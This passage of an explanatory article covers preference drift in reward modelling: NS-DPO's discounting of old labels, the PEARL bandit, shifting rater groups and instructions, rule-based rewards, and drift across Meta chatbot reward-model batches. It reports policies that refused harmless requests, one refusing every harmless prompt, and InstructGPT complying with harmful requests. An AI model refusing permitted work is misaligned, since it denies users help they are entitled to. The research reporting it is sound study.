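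The people who came to rely on fewer features may have learned what mattered most to them, since there is evidence that people work out their preferences while making decisions. In that case, their later choices are the better guide to their preferences. Or they may have grown tired of reading eight features for each patient and looked only at the one they cared about most, in which case their earlier choices are better. Both explanations predict the same labels, so it's often impossible to tell from the choices alone which is right. The sessions lasted 22 minutes and were nearly two days apart, which makes tiredness a less likely cause of a trend that lasted all week, but people could still have become bored with the task.

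The same problem arises with AI responses. If a rater used to prefer the long paragraph on sunsets 80% of the time and now prefers it 40%, the rater may have concluded that most people who ask want a short answer, or may have stopped reading to the end. The same importance weights would make the old labels match the new ones in both cases, but a developer would want to apply them only in the first.

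The right remedy depends on why a person's answers changed, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. Giving recent labels more weight suits people whose views have matured. If someone's answers only fluctuate, training methods that tolerate noisy labels are a better fit. For people who haven't yet formed a view, the researchers suggest presenting more choices and waiting for their preferences to settle.

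The reasons participants gave may not settle the question either. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers relied on few features, according to the fitted models, but said that more had mattered. If they had deliberately narrowed their criteria, they would probably have said so. The mismatch fits people who still cared about the other features but had stopped looking at them, as well as people who don't know how they decide.

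## Non-stationary DPO: discounting old labels

When preferences themselves have changed, a developer can give recent labels more weight than old ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) builds this into DPO as non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which keeps every old comparison but reduces its influence with age. NS-DPO assumes that the prompts and responses stay the same while preferences change. OCRM also reweights old comparisons, but it does so because the responses have changed, and it assumes that preferences have not.

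### Scores that change over time

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each response one fixed score. The time-dependent version lets the score vary with the time t at which the rater chose:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(q, a, t) − r(q, b, t))

If the paragraph on sunsets scores 1.39 above the one-liner in January and 0.41 below it in June, raters prefer the paragraph 80% of the time in January and 40% in June. This is concept shift because the preference changed while the texts stayed the same.

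The idea of letting Bradley-Terry scores change over time comes from sport, where two teams' chances of beating each other can differ from year to year. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces it to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who applied it to sports results in 1994, and notes its role in the Glicko ratings used in chess. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates the changing scores with few assumptions about how they change, and seeks guarantees that hold even when the results don't follow a Bradley-Terry model.

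A sports statistician may want the whole history of each team's strength, but a developer needs only the current scores. NS-DPO therefore fits one set of scores, for the present time T, to all the comparisons. It multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

−γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

The newest labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, and a label 50 steps old has a weight of 0.08. If each step is a day, the weight halves in about two weeks. If each step is a month, it takes more than a year.

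The rest of the derivation follows DPO, with β log [π/π_ref] in place of each score. Son and colleagues add only one parameter, γ, to DPO, and setting it to 1 recovers the original method.

To see what the discount does, suppose raters judge the two sunset responses 20 times at each of 100 steps. They preferred the paragraph 80% of the time until 20 steps ago and have preferred it 40% of the time since. The table shows the preference probability that a model would fit to these 2,000 labels, along with their effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label:

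| γ | Weight of a label 50 steps old | Effective number of labels | Estimated preference for the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 2,000 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1,850 | 69% |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 1,190 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 770 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 380 | 45% |
| 0.7 | almost 0 | 110 | 40% |

Ordinary DPO still strongly favors the paragraph because 80% of the labels predate the change. With γ at 0.95, the estimate is much closer to the truth but still wrongly favors the paragraph. Stronger discounts identify the preferred response correctly, but their estimates depend on far fewer labels.

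### What the theory assumes

Non-stationary DPO needs a timestamp for every comparison. The prompt distribution and the reference model must stay the same over time, and the proof also assumes that the time of a comparison is independent of its prompt and responses. In the terms used for comparisons, P(x) is fixed and only P(y|x) changes, so the theory does not cover covariate shift.

The proof covers log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of d fixed features determines how likely each response is. At each step, some setting of the weights gives the best policy for the current preferences. Son and colleagues assume that the total distance this best setting moves, summed over all steps, is at most a known amount B. Within that limit, preferences can change all at once or a little at every step.

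The data must also include comparisons from every time step, with a fixed minimum and maximum number per step. A developer who collected labels in two bursts a year apart would not meet this condition. Nobody could tell from those labels when during the year preferences had changed, although a discount would still give more weight to the second burst.

### Learning error and tracking error

Son and colleagues split the error in the fitted weights into two parts. Learning error comes from having a finite number of noisy labels, and exists even if preferences never change. Tracking error comes from estimating current preferences from labels that reflect earlier ones. In the table, the gap between 54% and 40% is tracking error, and the random variation from having only 770 effective labels is learning error.

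A stronger discount reduces the bound on tracking error, which is proportional to B / (1 − γ)^(3/2). But it also leaves less usable data, and this raises the bound on the policy's overall shortfall. The theory balances these effects by setting

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

The discount should be stronger when there is more drift and weaker when there are more weights to estimate. In the synthetic experiment described below, the best setting of the eight weights moves a total distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps of data, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Outside a simulation, nobody knows B in advance, so a developer would have to guess γ or choose it by testing on recent labels.

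With this γ, the expected regret, which is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the trained one, is at most proportional to

d √B n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons with drift and four times as many without. Both rates are upper limits, and part of the difference may come from the proofs. Son and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of DPO with noisy labels that also arrived at n^(−1/4), although its preferences did not drift.

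The rate also assumes a fixed amount of total drift, B. Because the theory caps the number of labels per step, collecting more data takes longer. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows as n^(1/4) instead of shrinking. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when preferences change and then settle, or change ever more slowly.

### Four simulated changes

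The experiments measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the trained policy's implied score is higher for the response that current preferences favor. They do not assess the text the policies write.

The synthetic test has 16 possible responses and 20 labels at each of 100 steps. Preferences stay fixed for 33 steps, change gradually over the next 33, and then stay fixed until the end. NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97. As γ got closer to 1, it became more like ordinary DPO, which did worst. When γ is 0.5, the 2,000 discounted labels count for only about as much as 60 equally weighted ones. That was enough to learn eight weights when preferences had already stopped changing, but a language model has far more to learn.

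Son and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which drops labels older than a cut-off and weights the rest equally. A window of 33 steps, matching the final stable period, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but took longer to train. Longer windows included labels from before preferences had settled, and accuracy fell.

For the other tests, the researchers used LoRA to train the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the first, a reward model called PairRM labeled UltraFeedback comparisons up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, labeled them from then on. The training set had 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers varied the share on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%. At 100%, every label from before the switch is the reverse of what ArmoRM would give. The share of the training signal that points the wrong way then follows from the discount alone:

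| ArmoRM takes over at step | Reversed labels, equal weights | Reversed labels, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

This explains why ordinary DPO failed to learn the current preferences when the switch was late and disagreement was high, while NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO and a variant called IPO by up to 20 points. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of the comparisons or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. The largest gains therefore depend on nearly every preference reversing, which seems unlikely to happen with human raters.

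In another test, the labels came from survey answers about global issues. The first 33 steps used American opinions, the last 33 used those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps in between mixed the two. NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for the methods without a discount. The data included only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 points between the two countries, so the change was again larger than it would be in a random sample of questions.

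This test also included a simple alternative, ordinary DPO with the time step written into the prompt, but it barely helped. In principle it should be able to help, because adding the date to the prompt turns concept shift into covariate shift. Preferences for "why are sunsets red, asked in January" stay the same, and only the mix of dates changes. But the test used step 101, which never appears in training, so the model had to extrapolate from earlier steps. It also had to learn how the time step relates to preferences, while NS-DPO builds in the assumption that newer labels are better.

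The last test used prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and switched the labels from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, each measured by a different output of ArmoRM. NS-DPO's lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. But the researchers set γ to 1 − log(100) / (100 − switch step), which depends on the time of the switch. If the logarithm is natural, this gives every label from before the switch a weight of less than 1%. A developer who knew exactly when the switch happened could drop the older labels instead.

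When preferences shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than DPO's. The printed formula for this shift has its two weights swapped, so preferences jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66. This is probably a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the experiment did not test a gradual shift toward safety.

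All the drift in these experiments was simulated, and the researchers assigned the time steps. Even the survey data contain no one who changed their mind, because the drift comes from replacing Americans with people from another country. In most tests, preferences settled at least 20 steps before the end. The results show that discounting works when preferences have changed greatly and then stopped changing. The kidney study found that changes over a week were small compared with the noise. In that situation, discounting could easily do more harm by losing labels than good by correcting drift.

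### When only the inputs change

Under pure covariate shift, old labels are as valid as new ones, so discounting them wastes data. With γ at 0.95, the 2,000 labels in the example are as informative as about 770 equally weighted labels, so random error is 1.6 times as large as it would be without discounting. If the model can represent the true preferences, discounting has no benefit to offset this loss, because an ordinary unweighted fit is already close to the best possible.

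Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO without drift, found that it matched ordinary DPO, and concluded that it does no harm when drift is absent or small. But they assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so the inputs did not change either, and the experiment did not test covariate shift. The discount reduced 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,850, which may still have been enough for this task, especially because a reward model, unlike human raters, gives the same label every time. The test set had only 500 pairs, so a loss of a point or two could also have gone unnoticed.

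Discounting old labels would do more harm if an old kind of prompt came back. If a developer collects comparisons every week and people ask about taxes mainly in spring, last year's tax comparisons have a weight of about 0.08 by the following spring, even though raters would still give all the same labels. Importance weights based on the prompts would instead give these comparisons more weight as tax questions became common again.

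Discounting can also help under covariate shift if the reward model or policy is misspecified. When each batch contains responses from the latest policy, the responses in recent comparisons are more like current ones than those in old comparisons, so discounting by age acts as crude importance weighting. It is therefore hard to tell from the success of discounting which kind of shift occurred. If a model trained with γ = 0.95 predicts this month's labels better than one trained with γ = 1, the raters may have changed their minds, or the model may fit current responses better because similar responses carry more weight in training.

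*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) tests age weighting on both kinds of change, though not with preference data. The method weights training examples by the reliability of their source, and age is one of its optional factors. The researchers used a dataset of 178 wines, where the task is to predict one of three classes from 13 measurements. They divided the data into five time periods and deliberately mislabeled 30% of the examples to imitate malicious contributors.

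In one experiment, older labels were more likely to be out of date. The table gives the error rate on test wines, averaged over 30 trials:

| Rate of label drift | Without age weighting | With age weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

In the other experiment, the researchers shifted the measurements of older wines and kept their labels. Age weighting then raised the error rate by 0.1 to 1.2 points at every level of drift.

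Zahn and colleagues conclude that age weighting helps when labels become outdated but not when the inputs shift. The direction is expected, but the evidence is thin. Age weighting clearly helped at only one of the five rates, and with so few wines, an isolated gain of 1.8 points could be chance. The second experiment also doesn't isolate covariate shift, because if an instrument reads higher than it used to, the same reading now belongs to a different wine, and P(y|x) can change along with P(x).

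### PEARL: drift that affects only some users

NS-DPO discounts all comparisons of the same age equally. If a quarter of users have changed their minds, it discounts the old labels of the other three quarters just as heavily. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a more selective approach for a system that chooses which response to show each user.

PEARL leaves the language models alone. A separate network of about 100,000 parameters predicts how a given user would rate each of several candidate responses. The system shows the user one candidate and learns only that candidate's rating. If it always showed the response with the highest predicted rating, it might never discover that the user had come to prefer something else. It therefore picks the response with the highest value of

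predicted rating + 4 × ε × uncertainty

Here ε is a running average of PEARL's prediction errors, kept separately for each user. After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1 for a user whose ratings have been easy to predict. If PEARL predicts 0.8 for a response and the user rates it 0.2, the error is 0.6. This raises ε to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the bonus for trying uncertain responses becomes 4.5 times as large.

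The uncertainty term depends on how many cases with a similar user and response the system has seen. In standard methods of this type, the term only falls as ratings accumulate. PEARL raises it again when an error exceeds the user's running average error. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, applies only to cases similar to the one with the error, and never takes the term above its starting level. A user who starts to prefer long answers may still want formal ones, so the aim is to explore length again without relearning formality.

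The researchers tested PEARL on the ratings in PRISM. They kept 5,011 interactions in which a person had rated four responses and the ratings differed widely. After training the network on half of each person's data, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that their favorite responses became their least favorite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data:

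| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without raising uncertainty | Always the highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| 75%, changing gradually | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.605 |

Choosing at random scored between 0.54 and 0.55. PEARL did better than simply following the predictions when ratings changed, and about as well when they did not. But its main new idea, raising the uncertainty selectively, added only 0.002 when a quarter of users changed or when the change was gradual. Most of the gain in those cases came from exploring more with users whose ratings had become hard to predict, and from the ordinary benefits of exploration.

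Uniform discounting did worse. With half the users inverted, a version that reduced its confidence in everything by 1% after each interaction scored 0.581, lower than always following the predictions. Reducing it by 0.1% scored 0.614, about the same as no discount. This is evidence for selective methods, but it does not show how NS-DPO would have done. The 1% version halves its confidence every 69 interactions, while about 1,500 users take turns. It also discounts the estimate of uncertainty, whereas NS-DPO discounts the training labels.

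Running ten passes also makes PEARL look better than it would in practice, because a real user would not rate the same responses ten times. The first pass is closest to actual use. On that pass, when 25% of users had changed, PEARL scored 0.013 lower than always following the predictions. There was no reliable difference at 50%, and PEARL scored 0.047 higher at 75%.

The drift is partial only in that some users change and others don't. Each user who changes reverses every rating, so the experiment includes no one who comes to want longer answers but still wants formal ones. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that after the inversion, errors were larger for users who had said they cared strongly about helpfulness, fluency or factuality. The correlations were below 0.2, though, and because every rating was inverted, they may reflect which preferences the network had learned best before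 the change.

PEARL also treats a surprising rating as a sign of drift, but careless raters produce large errors without changing their minds, and so do new kinds of response that the network was not trained on (covariate shift). This confusion does little harm in a system that can ask again, since trying other responses is reasonable whether the kind of response is new or the preference has changed. A developer with a fixed set of old comparisons has to decide which to discount, and large errors alone do not show whether the old labels have become wrong.

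## New raters and new instructions: when the kind of shift depends on what was recorded

A preference probability can change when a developer hires different raters, even if no rater changes their mind. The survey test of NS-DPO simulated this kind of drift. Whether the change is concept shift or covariate shift, and whether the old labels might be reusable, depends on what the developer recorded about each rater.

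### One preference rate from two groups

Suppose raters fall into groups, and let g stand for a rater's group. The overall preference probability is an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the raters:

P(y|x) = Σ_g P(g|x) P(y|x, g)

P(g|x) is the share of comparison x's raters who belong to group g. If the developer assigns raters at random, this share is the same for every comparison.

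Two groups of raters compare a concise response and a detailed response to the same prompt. Group 1 prefers the concise response 80% of the time and group 2 prefers it 30% of the time. In the first batch, 70% of raters come from group 1, so the concise response wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the time. For the next batch, the developer switches vendors, and only 30% of raters come from group 1. The concise response now wins 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% of the time. The majority preference has reversed, though neither group's preferences have changed. A reward model fitted to the first batch would score the concise response 0.62 above the detailed one, and a model fitted to the second batch would score it 0.20 below.

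The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input:

| Input x | What changed | What stayed the same | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and responses | Preference probability, from 65% to 45% | Distribution of the texts | Concept shift |
| Prompt, responses and rater's group | Group 1's share, from 70% to 30% | Preference within each group, 80% and 30% | Covariate shift |

Both rows describe the same labels.

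Amos Storkey named this situation source component shift in his 2009 book chapter *When Training and Test Sets Are Different*. The data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions of the sources change. In Storkey's basic case, nobody knows which source produced a given data point, as in preference data without rater records. Moreno-Torres and colleagues took the core of their definition of covariate shift from the same chapter.

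A hidden source also explains the odd 2009 definition of covariate shift as a change in P(y|x). That definition attributes the change to a latent (unrecorded) variable. Recording that variable and adding it to x would bring the definition close to the usual one.

A source can affect the inputs as well as the labels. In PRISM, people rated answers to prompts they had written themselves, so a new mix of participants would change both the prompts and the preferences. P(g|x) would differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer who hadn't recorded the groups would see both P(x) and P(y|x) change.

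### What a record of the group allows

If the rater's group was recorded, the developer can reweight the old comparisons to match any mix of the groups they contain, without collecting new labels. The importance weights are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 for group 1 and 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 for group 2. Suppose the first batch has 1,000 labels on this pair. Group 1 gave 700 of them and chose the concise response 560 times, and group 2 gave 300 and chose it 90 times. After weighting, the concise response has 560 × 0.43 + 90 × 2.33 = 450 wins out of 1,000, which matches the 45% in the second batch. Reweighting reduces precision, since the weighted labels are about as informative as 570 equally weighted ones.

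A reward model that takes the group as an input doesn't need the weights. It can learn the 80% and the 30% separately, and the developer can later average them in any proportion or use the one that fits the current user. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who reads it, so it can only fit an average that depends on which raters were hired.

The recorded data don't determine which average to use. In the example, the concise response wins overall whenever group 1 makes up more than 40% of the mix. Group 1's share could easily be above 40% among the hired raters but below it among the current users or the wider public, or the reverse, and no amount of data would settle which population should count. OpenAI researchers raised this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes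 InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight. They also suggest training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, but note that a model built for one group can still affect everyone else.

Raters within a group also disagree. Suppose half of group 1 prefers the concise response 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, for an average of 80%. If the new vendor's group 1 raters all resemble the second half, the true rate in the second batch is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 30% = 40.5%, but reweighting by group still gives 45%. The remaining gap of 4.5 points is concept shift, given the recorded groups.

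Useful categories have to be narrow enough that their members judge alike, and broad enough that the old data already include people from each one. If the developer kept dividing the groups until each rater had their own category, every change in who does the rating would be covariate shift, and only a change in how one person judges would be concept shift. But a newly hired rater has no old labels, so there would be nothing to reweight.

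### How much real groups differ

The best recent measurement comes from researchers at Meta. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for public speaking tips, and picked the best of four responses. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. The other three expressed different values, for example religious tradition, secular reasoning and a balance of the two. People chose the default answer at very different rates:

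| Country | Chose the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With a rater pool that was 70% American and 30% Indian, the default answer would win 53% of these choices. Reversing the proportions would lower that to 43%. This 10-point drop is about half the swing in the invented example, but still large enough to look like a serious change in taste.

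Part of the gap may be covariate shift, because most participants outside the United States read professional translations. Half of the Indian participants read the texts in English, so comparing only that half with the Americans would rule out translation as an explanation.

Country also predicted people's values poorly. Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the default answer and scored the rest on two scales from the World Values Survey. The five countries had similar scores, but people within each country varied widely. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A developer who recorded only the country would therefore miss most of the variation on those scales.

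Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 American and German participants rate responses drawn from the same set of 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related topics. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds. On that reading, if a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above some point on the toxicity scale, a man has about a 45% chance.

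Differences like these need not change any preference label. Participants rated one response at a time, and a group that finds every response a little less toxic will still rank the responses in the same order. A comparison is affected only if groups disagree about the gap between the two responses. The separate models that Ali and colleagues trained on each group's ratings provide some evidence of such disagreement. Models trained on the ratings of liberal, White and female participants scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on those of conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. But that result may also depend on how the researchers turned ratings into training pairs.

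Members of the same group did not agree much either. For toxicity, agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Other studies found little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters decided which of two actions was preferable in a described situation, and ten raters judged each situation. The recorded demographic groups picked the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. However, most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and averaging over many situations can hide disagreements that cancel out.

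Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of contractors from the same vendors, without the screening test that the original raters had passed, and these contractors ranked the models in much the same order as the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, a drop of less than three points. But the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels, so we can't infer much from these results about raters from a different population.

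Whether groups appear to differ also depends on the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes two secular replies, the labels can't reveal this. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none emphasizing economic and physical security. A developer could therefore replace all the raters and see little change in the labels, then see the groups diverge a few batches later when a new policy writes more varied responses, even though the rater mix might not have changed for months.

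To make such differences visible, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, and used this method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. They compare it with two older collections, which differ in what they recorded about the raters:

| Dataset | Raters | Labels linked to raters | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | No | 1 |
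| PRISM | 1,500 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Nobody can reweight the Anthropic data by rater group, because the published labels don't identify the raters. PRISM allows reweighting, but each prompt has a single rater, so it is hard to separate a group's preferences from its choice of prompts. The shared prompts in Community Alignment let researchers compare groups on the same responses.

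A developer who collects several labels per comparison can still lose the record of individual raters' choices by combining them. Majority voting also exaggerates a change in the mix of raters. If three randomly chosen raters judge each comparison in the running example, the concise response wins the vote 72% of the time in the first batch and 43% in the second. That is a drop of 29 points, compared with 20 for individual labels.

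### Instructions that nobody had followed yet

Raters also follow written instructions on what counts as better. If the instructions change, the same person may label the same texts differently. A developer could again record the instruction version, add it to x and call the change covariate shift, because the preference probability under each version stays the same.

Reclassifying the shift doesn't help when the developer replaces one version of the instructions with another. The old version's share of the labels falls from 100% to zero, so every old comparison gets an importance weight of 0 / 1 = 0, and the old data contain no comparisons made under the new version. For example, somebody asks how to open a locked car without the key, and one response explains how while the other declines. The old instructions put helpfulness first, and 90% of raters prefer the explanation. If the new instructions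 put avoiding harm first, that rate might be 70% or 20%, and the old labels fit either figure equally well.

The loss is smaller if the new instructions affect only some comparisons. The question about sunsets raises no conflict between helpfulness and harm, so its old labels should still apply. The developer can keep such labels and collect new ones for comparisons where the old and new instructions would lead to different labels, provided somebody can identify those comparisons.

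In InstructGPT, an early documented case, the roughly 40 contractors labeling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They had not done so during training because it would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse, which they left to later work. Raters therefore judged the finished policy by a different standard from the one used to train the reward model.

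Raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The instructions may still have made a difference, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, so InstructGPT could win by either standard. The two standards also conflict on only some prompts. Contractors marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content, although helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict on others. Where the standards conflicted, the model behaved as the training instructions would suggest. It usually complied with harmful requests, which the researchers call perhaps its greatest limitation, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

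The training labels didn't all follow one standard either, because the researchers kept revising the instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure. A version number stored with each label would let a developer find the labels that a revision had made obsolete. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how different instructions affect labels. The direct test would give similar raters the same comparisons under two versions of the instructions, which their own evaluation did not do.

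### Replacing labels with a written rule

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), another OpenAI team, write in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety data can become outdated as guidelines change in response to more capable models or new user behavior, and that fixing this often means relabeling or collecting new data.

Vague instructions also make the choice of raters matter more, because raters have to rely more on their own judgment. In one of the team's experiments, when judging responses to messages about self-harm, some raters favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A more precise instruction could have removed that preference regardless of which raters the team hired.

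Their alternative is to write the guidelines as rules and have a language model apply them. They split each guideline into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = reward model score + Σ w_i φ_i

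Here φ_i is usually the probability of statement i and w_i is its weight. To set the weights, the team generated four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. The fitting procedure penalizes the weights unless the combined score of each better response is at least 1 point higher than that of each worse one. If an outdated reward model scores a needless refusal 2 points above a helpful answer, the rules must score the helpful answer 3 points higher to avoid the penalty. The reward model still reflects the old labels, and the rule scores offset them where the guidelines have changed.

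When a guideline changes, the developer rewrites the rules and refits the weights, which takes minutes on a laptop. The responses are still relabeled, but a model does it. People labeled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues added the rules to a reward model trained with outdated safety labels. On its own, that reward model produced a policy that refused too many harmless requests. They report that the rules reduced these refusals by 10% and also improved safety. The comparison shows that rules can repair a policy trained on old labels, but it does not show how much of the problem came from the change in guidelines, since the old and new data could differ in other ways.

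In the first attempt with fresh human labels, the policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Raters had been free to choose which responses to include in each comparison, and the instructions didn't specify how often to include a needless refusal, so only a third of the harmless prompts had one as a bad example. The individual labels could all have been correct, since the fault was in the mix of responses. Instructions can therefore distort the inputs as well as the labels when raters help to produce the texts.

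After the team corrected the mix, researchers compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The policy trained on human safety labels never produced disallowed content but answered only 85% of harmless requests. The policy trained with rules avoided disallowed content 97% of the time and answered 97% of harmless requests.

The usefulness of the rules depends on how accurately the grader applies them. The largest grader was right about 94% of the statements on average, but only 83% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request. The smallest was right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss. As with any AI judge, these error rates could change when the policy's writing changes.

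Rules also work best when people can state the standard explicitly. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggest using human labels for qualities like overall coherence. If a developer changes what raters should value in an essay, people will probably have to read and judge the essays again.

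## Meta's social chatbots: telling the kinds apart across batches

A developer needs to find out what changed before deciding whether to reweight, discount or replace old comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four successive reward models for Meta's social chatbots predicted raters' choices in four dated batches of comparisons. Older reward models did badly on newer batches, which could be due to new responses, new preferences or both.

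### Four reward models and four batches

The chatbots are AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted them to be engaging, so raters chose the more engaging of two responses. In static annotation, the rater read an existing conversation and compared two possible final responses. In interactive annotation, the rater chatted with the character and compared two responses at each turn.

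Whenever a new batch came in, Meta trained a reward model on everything collected up to that point. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model favored the response the rater had chosen:

| Type of chat and latest training batch | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Static, October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
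| Static, November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Static, December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Interactive, September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Interactive, October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Interactive, November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Interactive, December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On static chats, the September model correctly predicted 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. The December model, trained on all four batches, correctly predicted 73.5% to 75.4% of each. Accuracy was lower on interactive chats, where the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and little better than chance on later ones. The December model reached only 63.1% to 66.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the dynamic nature of live conversation. Raters also write the user's side of an interactive chat, so when the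 raters change, the inputs change too, along with any change in preferences.

On all the static data combined, accuracy rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December model. Most of that gain came from training on more of the batches, since accuracy on the September batch rose by less than two points.

### How much conflict the accuracies allow

Harder comparisons don't explain the drops. In the Llama 2 project, raters' choices became less decisive over time, which would make them harder for any reward model to predict. Here, the October model correctly predicted 72.1% of October's static comparisons, almost the same as the September model's score on September's. October's choices were about as predictable as September's, but the September model had not learned how to predict them.

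A change in preferences could explain the drop by itself only if it was very large. Suppose the September model is equally accurate on every kind of comparison, and a fraction f of October's labels are the reverse of what September's raters would have given. Its accuracy on October's batch is then

72.5% × (1 − f) + 27.5% × f

which equals 57.2% when f is 34%. For interactive chats, the same calculation gives 49%. The two batches are dated 25 days apart, so a third to a half of all preferences would have had to reverse in less than a month.

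One model could not easily fit labels that conflicted this much. If September's and October's comparisons were otherwise alike and a third of the preferences had reversed, a model trained on both batches could be right only about half the time on that third, which would bring its average accuracy down to about 65%. The October model scored about 72% on each batch. Nie and colleagues also conclude that the batches are compatible. They credit Meta's decision to keep the annotation guidelines consistent and adjust them only when product changes required it.

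### Recognizing a batch by its style

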